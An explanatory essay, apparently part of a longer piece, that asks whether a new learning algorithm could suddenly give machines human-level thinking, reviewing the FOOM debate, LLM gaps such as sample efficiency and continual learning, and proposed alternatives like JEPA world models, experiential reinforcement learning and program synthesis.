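# Could a sudden software breakthrough give machines human-level thinking?

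## What would count as a sudden software breakthrough?

In a sudden software breakthrough, someone would find the right learning algorithm, and existing computers would soon think about as well as humans, without a new kind of chip or a larger data center. This scenario rests on an old idea that machines lack only the right software to reach human-level thinking. Some researchers instead expect human-level artificial intelligence to come from further work on current methods, or expect any new method to start out weak and improve visibly over years.

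### Compute, data and algorithms

Progress in AI has three inputs. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Data is the material a system learns from, such as text, images, recorded games or its own practice attempts. Algorithms are the procedures that turn compute and data into ability. A better algorithm achieves the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute.

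Algorithms already improve quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold, so a fixed level of performance needs only a third as much compute each year. The three factors multiply to 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". The algorithmic figure is uncertain, and the report cites one estimate of sixfold for recent models. A software breakthrough would have to stand out from these yearly efficiency gains, which are already severalfold.

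### How developers build a present-day system

Nearly all leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), and nearly all LLMs are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose results depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a transformer, the calculation at each word can draw directly on every earlier word, and training determines how much each one counts.

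In the first stage of training, developers collect an enormous body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. After "The capital of France is", the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the next token is "Paris" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −log(0.2), about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty would have been about 0.1. The software uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the penalty, adjusts all of them slightly, and moves on to more text. Training thus minimizes the total penalty, which is the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over all the tokens. The network learns grammar and geography because they help it predict, without anyone entering them by hand.

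After this stage, a network can continue text, but its continuation doesn't always answer a question. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations, and then on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a separate network learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the LLM's weights to favor answers that the separate network scores highly.

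Some tasks don't need a human judge, because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. The LLM attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more probable. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later training stages, which often consist of artificial tasks with rewards, have begun to match and overtake text prediction as the part of training that uses the most compute.

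Once the system is in use, it can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It can also generate several attempts and choose among them, look things up, or run code. These steps use more compute per question and usually improve the answers, but the network's weights stay fixed unless developers train it again. After a week of work on a company's accounts, the system can draw on that work only through text it is given, such as notes saved from earlier sessions.

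This recipe has achieved a great deal. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. AI runs proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. AI also moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. The list also includes a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed-ups that quantum computers can offer, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Even so, Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the recipe as it stands will not reach human-level AI. One of the gaps is the lack of lasting learning.

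### Evolutions and paradigm shifts

Among the advances that might fill the gaps, Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from true paradigm shifts. An evolution adds to the present method, and a large research community is already working on such additions with the largest models. Their example is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience after it goes into use and retains what it learns. A developer might add a procedure that updates some of a transformer's weights every night from the day's work, leaving most of the system unchanged.

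A paradigm shift replaces the core with a completely new architecture or a new way of optimizing it. Genewein and colleagues mention a possible move to spiking neurons, artificial units that communicate in brief pulses as brain cells do, perhaps on chips designed for them. Most of the recipe above would then have to change. For example, the nudging step relies on outputs that vary smoothly, but a pulse either happens or doesn't. They think such shifts are likely to come when progress on the present method stalls, and that what the shifts will involve is nearly impossible to predict.

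The distinction is less clear than the names suggest. The definition depends partly on how many people are already working on a topic. Genewein and colleagues discuss Mamba and S4 among the evolutions, but a strict reader could call them new architectures because they can work without the transformer's way of relating each word to every other. Continual learning might also need an entirely new learning rule. The most useful test is probably how much of the existing approach a developer would have to discard.

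### A sudden idea or a sudden jump in ability

"Sudden" can describe the arrival of an idea or a leap in what machines can do. People often confuse the two, and an invented example shows how different they can be.

Suppose a lab scores AI systems on a fixed list of 1,000 office tasks. The best system can do 400, and that number has risen by 50 every year since the lab began counting. One night a researcher thinks of an entirely new learning rule. The first program to use it can do 30 tasks. Colleagues improve it, and after five years it matches the old method, which can do 650 by then. After that, it gains 60 tasks a year. The idea came in one night, but the lab's chart of best scores shows only a slightly faster rise.

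Now suppose instead that twelve teams spend four years working on twelve components of a new design, publishing as they go. None of the components surprises anyone, and the design does nothing useful until all twelve are in place. When the last team finishes, the best score rises from 600 to 950 within a month. The lab has made seven years' worth of progress in that month without anyone having a sudden insight.

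*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses weapons to show that technologies can improve gradually or suddenly. Individual inventions in gunmaking went from nonexistent to working in short intervals, but guns as a whole improved roughly smoothly, from weapons worse than a crossbow through the arquebus and the musket to the rifle. With nuclear weapons, physics forces a jump, because a fission chain reaction will not occur at all until several separate achievements are combined.

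As in the lab with the twelve teams, we can measure a jump in years and define a discontinuity as a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The threshold for "many" is a matter of choice. If a score rises by a steady amount each year, the size of the jump in years is the gain divided by that amount. If progress multiplies, as it does in algorithmic efficiency, a step by a factor $g$ in a field that normally improves by a factor $r$ each year is worth $\log g / \log r$ years. The same invention is therefore a smaller discontinuity in a faster-moving field. For example, a method that cut the compute needed for a given performance a thousandfold would be worth 6.3 years if the usual rate is threefold a year, but only 3.9 years if it is sixfold.

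Progress can also be extremely fast without being discontinuous. The essay's example is world economic output over the last 10,000 years. The Industrial Revolution fits a single curve that had been steepening all along, even though it looks sudden on a scale of millennia. In such cases the fair comparison is with the steepening curve, because almost any later growth would look like a discontinuity against a straight line drawn through the early years.

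Whether progress looks sudden also depends on how it is measured. If a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the whole task, raising reliability on each step from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the overall success rate from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see little progress and then a surge. Genewein and colleagues point out that at least some apparent discontinuities in AI may be artifacts of the metric.

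### What "human-level" means

The phrase "human-level thinking" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that a machine's answers, programs or chess moves are as good as a person's. It can also mean that a machine can learn as well as a person, working out how to do an unfamiliar job without engineers preparing it first.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence, used chess as an example in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). Chess programs had reached grandmaster level by then, but they had no mechanism for dividing a position into parts and analyzing those separately, as people do. They made up for it with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times in the case of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. McCarthy thought that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match a person, its designers have not understood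 the mechanism that the person uses.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a new paradigm is needed, and focuses on the ability to learn. In robotics, for example, he expects that nobody will have to do research and development to get good robot-control software. Economists tend to assume that engineers will have to do it, and researchers who expect LLMs to reach human-level thinking tend to assume that future AI systems will. A person given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at using it within a few hours, with no redesign of the brain, and Byrnes thinks a human-level machine would do the same. He also gives the example of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention, which he judged AI systems in 2025 to be nowhere near doing.

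AI could conceivably match human results in most occupations through vast amounts of training aimed at each one. That would transform the economy and might not require a new paradigm. The dispute about a missing algorithm is mostly about a more demanding standard, which requires a system to learn and do nearly all the intellectual work people can, without people making up for what it lacks.

### Where the idea came from

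The British mathematician I. J. Good observed in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains his famous version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

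Good did not expect the first such machine to come from a single idea. He thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. In 1962 he suspected that programming alone might not be enough, and that the machine might need random-looking networks something like the brain's. By 1965 he thought it would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement and be taught somewhat like a child. Designers would find the right settings by successive approximation, and only after many people have "talked big, and others have built small". He expected the abrupt advance to come after this work. He thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

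McCarthy wrote in 2007 that most AI researchers believed human-level intelligence required new fundamental ideas, and that its arrival therefore couldn't be predicted. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if people had known how to program them. In undated slides, he gave the date as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." and said bigger neural nets would not be enough. That answer looks less safe now that bigger networks have turned out to do a great deal, although the transformer was also a new idea. Whether bigger networks can do everything is still in dispute.

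Most later writers start from an argument that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had on a blog in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected that at some point an AI would "go FOOM", meaning it would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours. One of his reasons was insight, which he defined as knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Another was that a smooth process can have a threshold. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 further neutrons, but grows if the average is 1.0006. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, the lower figure leaves two or three after 10,000 generations, while the higher one gives about 400,000. A very small change might push an AI that improves itself past a similar threshold.

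Hanson had offered a historical test two weeks earlier. In the 1960s the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to build software tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced working hypertext and gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse in 1968, so it can hardly have lacked insight. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered such comparisons by arguing that inventing better tools doesn't change the inventors' brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with.

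Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed sharply about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson took seriously Lenat's conclusion that AI mainly lacked knowledge and that architecture was overrated. If that is right, a new architecture is unlikely to bring a leap. Yudkowsky considered Cyc hopeless even on a computer the size of a moon, because it lacked the hidden machinery that makes knowledge usable. LLMs partly support both views, since they needed an enormous amount of content, but a general learning algorithm extracted it from ordinary text.

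In a December 8 post, Yudkowsky asked the underlying question of how much of the AI problem reduces to large insights and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty". Hanson returned to it in *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010). He wrote that nobody expects a grand theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than the rest, because cities work well by getting many details right. Minds also have many parts that depend on one another, he argued, so they too should improve gradually. The comparison is good if minds are like cities in this respect, but Hanson simply asserts that no theory of mind could deliver huge gains all at once. Byrnes believes that the human brain proves there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that LLMs do not have it.

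## What do today's systems lack, and what is proposed in their place?

Critics of LLMs mostly agree on what is missing, even when they disagree on how to fix it. LLMs need enormous amounts of data, and their weights stop changing once they go into use. They also do poorly on long projects with no clear measure of success, and they sometimes fail at things most people find easy. The case for a new learning algorithm depends on how large these gaps are and whether further work on LLMs is closing them.

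### Learning from little data

Sample efficiency means how little data or experience a learner needs to become competent. A learner driver in Florida has to log 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving software has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, plus billions in simulation. This comparison comes from *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online publication Transformer. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the software has had about 130,000 times as much practice on real roads alone.

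That ratio overstates the gap. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles, but nobody knows how few miles would have been enough. The teenager also starts with about sixteen years of seeing, moving and riding in cars. Even so, nobody has yet trained a general-purpose learner on sixteen years' worth of video and virtual worlds and then taught it to drive in 50 hours.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls close to a millionfold difference. That figure fits the upper part of his range, since 200 trillion tokens is a million times what a person takes in, while 10 trillion is 50,000 times.

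One common objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. At two bits per letter, the genome is actually less than one gigabyte, which strengthens his case. Evolution could therefore have supplied a good learning procedure, but hardly the learned content. Another objection is that children take in far more than words. Patel accepts that sight and sound might bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but points out that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as anyone else.

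The most technical objection starts from the brain's size. Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain has around 100 trillion connections, against roughly 5 trillion weights in a leading model by Patel's estimate. Perhaps LLMs just need to grow. Patel answers with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

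Here $L$ is the average prediction penalty, $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is a floor that no model can get below. The middle term is the penalty for too small a network, and the last term is the penalty for too little data. When a developer splits a compute budget optimally between network size and data, $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}=\beta B/D^{\beta}$. An infinitely large network would remove the middle term. The data term could then grow by a factor of $1+\beta/\alpha$ without raising the total, so the network could match the original $L$ with $(1+\beta/\alpha)^{1/\beta}$ times less data. The fitted values, $\alpha\approx0.34$ and $\beta\approx0.28$, make that about 8.5 times less, which Patel rounds to ten.

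So if the formula holds, size alone can't make up a gap of many thousands. Whether it holds is very uncertain, since this conclusion extends a curve fitted to the models of 2022 to infinite size. The formula also describes a network learning to predict text from scratch, whereas a trained LLM can pick things up quickly. For example, it can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once.

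Patel's best evidence comes from the training that follows pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write example solutions and marking schemes, in fields as narrow as polishing Word documents, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. An LLM can learn from a manual in one session with little data, but it doesn't retain what it learned, and deeper skills still take a great deal of data.

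LLMs are still useful despite these limitations. Patel points out that a company can train a model once, at enormous expense, and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Poor sample efficiency hardly matters for common tasks, but it does matter in work where each situation is new and no amount of advance practice would cover it. People disagree a good deal about how much work is like that.

### Lasting learning and open-ended projects

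A new employee is often more trouble than help for the first few weeks, but after six months they know which client hates phone calls and why the March sales figures look odd. Saved notes can give an LLM only part of this knowledge, because they take up room in its input and much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to write down.

The obvious remedy, training the network further on each day's work, tends to damage what it has already learned. Its knowledge is spread over weights that many skills share, so adjusting them for new material can disrupt the old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers avoid it in ordinary training by mixing all the subjects together, but a system that learns on the job gets its material in whatever order it arrives.

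In an earlier essay, Patel gave the lack of continual learning as a reason to doubt that human-level AI was close. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is less skeptical than Patel on many particular points. They disagree partly about whether better notes and longer inputs can substitute for learning. These can help a lot in a job where the important facts are easy to state, but probably less in one that requires skill gained through practice.

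Long, open-ended projects are hard for a related reason. As the previous section explained, much of the later training of LLMs relies on tasks that a program can check. If the task is to build a profitable company over five years, each attempt yields only one result, which depends partly on luck and doesn't show which of ten thousand decisions mattered. A training method that needs hundreds of attempts per task can't be used directly on such a project. People do learn from these projects, even though they may get only three or four tries in a career.

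The length of a project alone is less of an obstacle than it was. Genewein and colleagues describe a long project, the translation of 500,000 lines of code, but the old program showed exactly what the new one had to do.

### Reliability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. To pass a group, a model must answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries. The same five models pass 86% of the groups on average, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passes 92%.

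Sixteen correct answers in a row is a strict requirement. If Astra's errors fell at random, its 97.8% accuracy on single tries would give a score of $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%. Its actual score is much higher because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. So the best model's remaining errors come less from random slips than from particular things it can't do.

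The people in the study also made mistakes. Working with pen and paper, they answered 91% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed every question that more than one of four people missed. The researchers did not ask them to answer each question sixteen times. However, the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, which biases the test against machines.

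About 73% of the models' wrong answers come from misreading pictures, such as miscounting objects or losing track of which way an arrow points. Extra reasoning time helps much less with pictures than with text. People did best on the visual questions and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the order was reversed for the models.

### Which gaps have closed

Three complaints about LLMs that were still common in 2025 no longer hold up well: that they had never made an original discovery, that they were hopeless at working independently on a computer, and that they stumbled over simple logic. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are original discoveries by any ordinary standard. Besides the results in the previous section, Kelly and colleagues cite a Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. AI agents translate large programs and find security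 holes with little help. Models almost always solve the logical deduction questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, the category where people did worst.

These successes are on tasks where a computer can check the work or the answer is short and definite. Developers can also produce unlimited practice for these tasks. Sample efficiency and lasting learning have improved much less, and they are the gaps most likely to need a new idea.

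Ilya Sutskever makes this argument by dividing recent AI history into periods. He co-founded OpenAI after working on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that showed how much large-scale training could achieve. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on better results by making everything bigger. Transformer quotes him as saying that now the scale is so big, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

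His periods are a little too neat. Training on problems with checkable answers, an important new method, spread during the supposed age of scaling. The results of 2026 also came largely from extending the existing recipe, after he had declared that age over. But he isn't alone in expecting to need new ideas. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, but gives a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to look for new architectures.

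### World models and JEPA

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes LLMs predict the wrong thing. He considers them a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his startup, AMI, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). A world model is a learned model of how situations change. A good one lets a system predict the results of an action before taking it.

One way to learn such a model is to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel, but most pixels don't matter. In a video of a car driving past a tree, the car's path is predictable and important, while the flutter of each leaf is neither. A program that must get every pixel right will still use much of its computation on the leaves. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns each piece of the video into a list of numbers, called a representation.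 A second network, the predictor, then predicts the representation of a missing piece from those of the rest. If the encoder omits details such as the flutter of the leaves, the predictor doesn't have to predict them.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a system of this kind on more than a million hours of internet video. Training minimizes

$$\left\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y,E_\theta(x))-\mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big)\right\rVert_1$$

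Here, $y$ is the complete video and $x$ is the same video with patches hidden. $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and $\Delta_y$ marks where the hidden patches were. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers.

The rest of the notation deals with a problem called collapse. If the encoder gives the same output for every video, prediction is trivial and the penalty falls to zero without the network having learned anything. LLMs don't have this problem, because the next word of a text is fixed and the network can't change it. To prevent collapse, V-JEPA 2 uses a second copy of the encoder to produce the targets. Training never adjusts that copy directly, which is what "sg" (stop-gradient) means. Its weights $\bar\theta$ follow a slow-moving average of the main encoder's weights, $\bar\theta\leftarrow m\bar\theta+(1-m)\theta$, with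 $m$ just below 1.

This trick works in practice, but researchers would prefer a method with a guarantee. *LeJEPA* (2025) replaces it with a penalty that pushes the representations to spread out in a round, bell-shaped cloud. A collapsed encoder would incur a large penalty because it puts everything at a single point. The paper proves that this shape gives the best worst-case performance on later tasks. But Das and Chaudhari showed in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) that the penalty doesn't achieve that shape in practice, and argued that the shape is the wrong target anyway. Their looser version matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image test in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

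To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with records of its movements. The user gives the system a picture of the desired result. The software runs 800 random actions through the predictor and measures how far each predicted result is from the representation of the goal picture. It keeps the best few and samples a new batch of similar actions. After ten rounds, the system carries out the chosen action, takes a new camera image, and plans the next action. Each action takes about 16 seconds to plan.

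The team tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each lab. It easily beat Octo, an earlier system that learns by imitating recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
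| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks are simple enough for a toddler. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, so they did part of the planning themselves. They also had to find a suitable camera position by hand. Planning further ahead is difficult because each prediction builds on the last, so errors add up, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

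*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate pictures and made the predictor much larger, with up to 8 billion weights and data from 12 kinds of robot. Its largest model, given only a picture of the final result, grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. Prediction error fell so smoothly with compute that a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights closely forecast the error of the 4- and 8-billion-weight models. Success on particular tasks improved less smoothly. In simulation, no model could push an object toward a target until its training had used around $10^{22}$ FLOP, after which all of them began to succeed.

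JEPA, the leading alternative to LLMs, has its own scaling laws, and its predictor is a transformer. A developer who adopted it would have to replace the training objective but could keep much of the existing system. JEPA also needs a kind of data that is in short supply, so startups now pay people to wear cameras on their heads while they cook and do laundry. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that present world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, OpenAI's small language model from 2019.

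LeCun hopes that the same approach will eventually cover abstract plans such as entering a new market, but the robot experiments don't test that. In October 2026, he and Randall Balestriero claimed that a small model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger, as Cadot (2026) reports in the French online magazine Numerama. That would be valuable, but a system also has to be able to use the picture.

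### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, and Richard Sutton, a founder of that field, expect LLMs to have trouble getting beyond what people know because LLMs learn mainly from what people have written. In their 2025 essay on the "Era of Experience", they propose systems that learn from their own actions over a whole lifetime instead of in short conversations. The rewards would come from measurable effects in the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer, and the systems could reason in ways that don't resemble human thought.

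Reinforcement learning is learning by trial, error and reward. One of its central methods, which Sutton helped to develop in the 1980s, is temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how good each situation $s$ is. After an action leads to a reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$, it makes the correction

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\eta\,[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,]$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 0.5, makes a move, and finds itself in a position that it rates at 0.7. There's no reward yet, because the game isn't over. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, it raises its estimate of the earlier position to 0.52. Over many games, news of wins and losses travels backward through the positions that led to them, and the program can learn from each move without waiting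 for the result.

The best demonstration of learning without human examples is still AlphaZero, which Silver's team introduced in 2017. Given only the rules of chess, it learned by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The same algorithm mastered other board games. Silver and Sutton's newer example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after practicing with a program that checks proofs. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that they date the start of the "era of experience" from AlphaProof. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof started from a language model that had already learned from human text.

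In both cases, the environment was ideal because the rules were exact, practice was easy, and a computer could immediately tell whether an attempt had succeeded. Hospitals and law firms have none of these conditions. AlphaZero also needed tens of millions of games, many more than any person could play, so learning from experience removes the need for human data but doesn't make a system sample-efficient.

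Adding a world model can help, because the learner can practice inside the model. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that learns a model of each video game and searches through it, averaged more than twice the human benchmark score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It still did badly at some games that require long exploration before any reward. A program that starts with no knowledge has to discover by chance that a key opens a door, which a person can guess from seeing them.

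Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to take the idea much further. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history, according to Fortune (2026). Sovereign AI, a British state fund that invested in the company, describes the goal as a "super learner" that discovers new knowledge from its own experience. Ineffable has no product, and investors funded it because they rate Silver highly. No measured result yet shows that his method works outside games and mathematics.

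### Symbols and programs

Before neural networks became dominant, most AI researchers tried to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. Neurosymbolic AI combines the two approaches. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for many years that neural networks alone handle rules badly. Someone who understands that $x+0=x$ can apply it to any number, even one they have never seen, but a network trained on examples may make mistakes on unfamiliar cases. Marcus wants systems that contain variables, rules and facts in a form they can manipulate directly.

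François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzles to test how well machines handle novelty, favors program synthesis, in which a system looks for a short program that explains a few examples and then runs it on new ones. Given that "3, 1, 2" becomes "1, 2, 3" and "9, 4" becomes "4, 9", the system might find the program "sort in increasing order", which works on a list of any length. This kind of learning can require very few examples, in this case only two.

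The right program is hard to find. With 50 basic operations and programs ten steps long, there are $50^{10}$ possibilities, or about $10^{17}$. A computer that tried a million a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Chollet proposes using a neural network to predict which operations are worth trying, much as an experienced programmer has a feeling for what will work.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, founded Unreasonable Labs on a related idea. He compares an LLM to a dense net whose mesh gets finer with more data and weights but always has some holes. He thinks people come up with truly new concepts, such as number or entropy, by continually revising a graph of concepts. His company aims to connect language models to a symbolic procedure of that sort. It raised $13.5 million in March 2026.

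Its main example is a design for a 3D-printed sheet that is strong, flexible and light, with a layered lattice modeled on a butterfly's wing. When two people at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so the system's design is weak evidence that it can invent a concept that LLMs can't.

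LLM developers have produced the strongest results from combining neural networks with symbolic programs. When an LLM writes a proof in Lean, a neural network proposes the steps and a symbolic program checks them. When an LLM writes and runs code to solve a problem, it is doing at least a loose form of program synthesis. Marcus and Chollet can fairly say that the symbolic part matters, but these combinations grew out of existing LLMs and software, so symbols look more like an addition to the current approach than a replacement for it.

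### Learning on the job

Some researchers want networks to keep learning while in use. The simplest design has one set of weights that holds general knowledge and stays fixed, and a smaller set that changes as the system works. Each new input $x_t$ updates the smaller set $w$ by a step such as $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla \ell(w_t;x_t)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size, $\ell$ measures how badly the network predicted the input, and $\nabla\ell$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. A surprising input therefore changes $w$ a lot, while a familiar one hardly changes it. The system can't forget its general knowledge because the weights that hold it never change.

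The system still has to fit what it learns into the smaller set, where new experiences can overwrite older ones. Learning from each customer's work also creates a practical problem for a company that serves millions of customers with one shared set of weights. The company must either store a separate set for each customer or mix together what the system learned from all of them, including their secrets.

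A robot experiment gives one of the clearer measurements of improvement through practice. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) describes RS-JEPA, which adds a "self-model" to V-JEPA 2's robot planner. As the robot practices, the self-model learns from where the arm actually ends up to predict which intermediate goals the arm can reach. Before practice, the system succeeded in 26 of 120 trials across six tasks, about the same as the older planner's 24. After 360 practice episodes, it succeeded in 64.

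RS-JEPA also adapted when the researchers halved the size of the movements its arm could make. It completed 11 peg insertions, compared with 3 for a rival system whose world model could not reflect the change. But the experiments involved only one arm, six tasks and a few hundred attempts, whereas an employee learns for years across thousands of unrelated tasks. Nobody has demonstrated anything close to that in a machine.

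### Do LLMs acquire these abilities anyway?

Defenders of LLMs reply that no replacement is necessary. They argue that a network has to model whatever produced a text to predict it very well, so a world model will form inside the network without anyone designing one. Two experiments described by Transformer test this idea on worlds small enough to check.

In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style network on written lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's. The network was given only the names of the squares, never a board or the rules, yet it learned to give legal moves. The researchers then found that they could tell from its internal activity which squares held which player's discs. When they altered this internal record of the board, the network's moves changed to fit the altered position. This showed that the network used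 the record to choose its moves, and that it had built a model of the board because the model helped it to predict the next move.

A later team trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City. The networks gave nearly flawless directions, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that those directions implied, it contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. These flaws made the networks bad at handling detours. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the share of valid routes fell from almost 100% to 67%, although a driver with an accurate map could have gone around the closures.

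These experiments show that training a network on prediction can produce an accurate world model, but that accurate predictions don't prove the network has one. An Othello board has 64 squares and the same simple rules everywhere, while Manhattan has thousands of intersections, each with its own restrictions. When the real structure is complicated and the test resembles the training data, a network can apparently predict well using a patchwork of local patterns. Both networks were tiny by present standards and were trained on only one kind of sequence, so neither result settles whether a leading LLM has an accurate world model.

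Leading models do show traces of the same weakness. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the familiar version of a riddle and missed a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. In one group of four spatial puzzles that shared the same logic, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three in only 11 of 324. If they had fully grasped the logic, such a small change should have made little difference. But these failures are rare, and the models get nearly everything else on the test right. The best models also make fewer of these mistakes than the rest.

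## Is software the obstacle rather than hardware, and what does the brain show?

Machines might learn less well than people only because they lack computing power. Researchers can check this by roughly estimating how much calculation the human brain does, since it is the only system known to think at a human level. If the largest computers already do more, their builders lack something besides hardware.

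### How much calculation does a brain do?

Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. Synapses differ in how strongly they pass on a spike, much as the weights in a neural network multiply their inputs by different numbers. Researchers can estimate the brain's computing power by multiplying the number of synapses by how often spikes cross each one and by the number of arithmetic operations needed to imitate one crossing.

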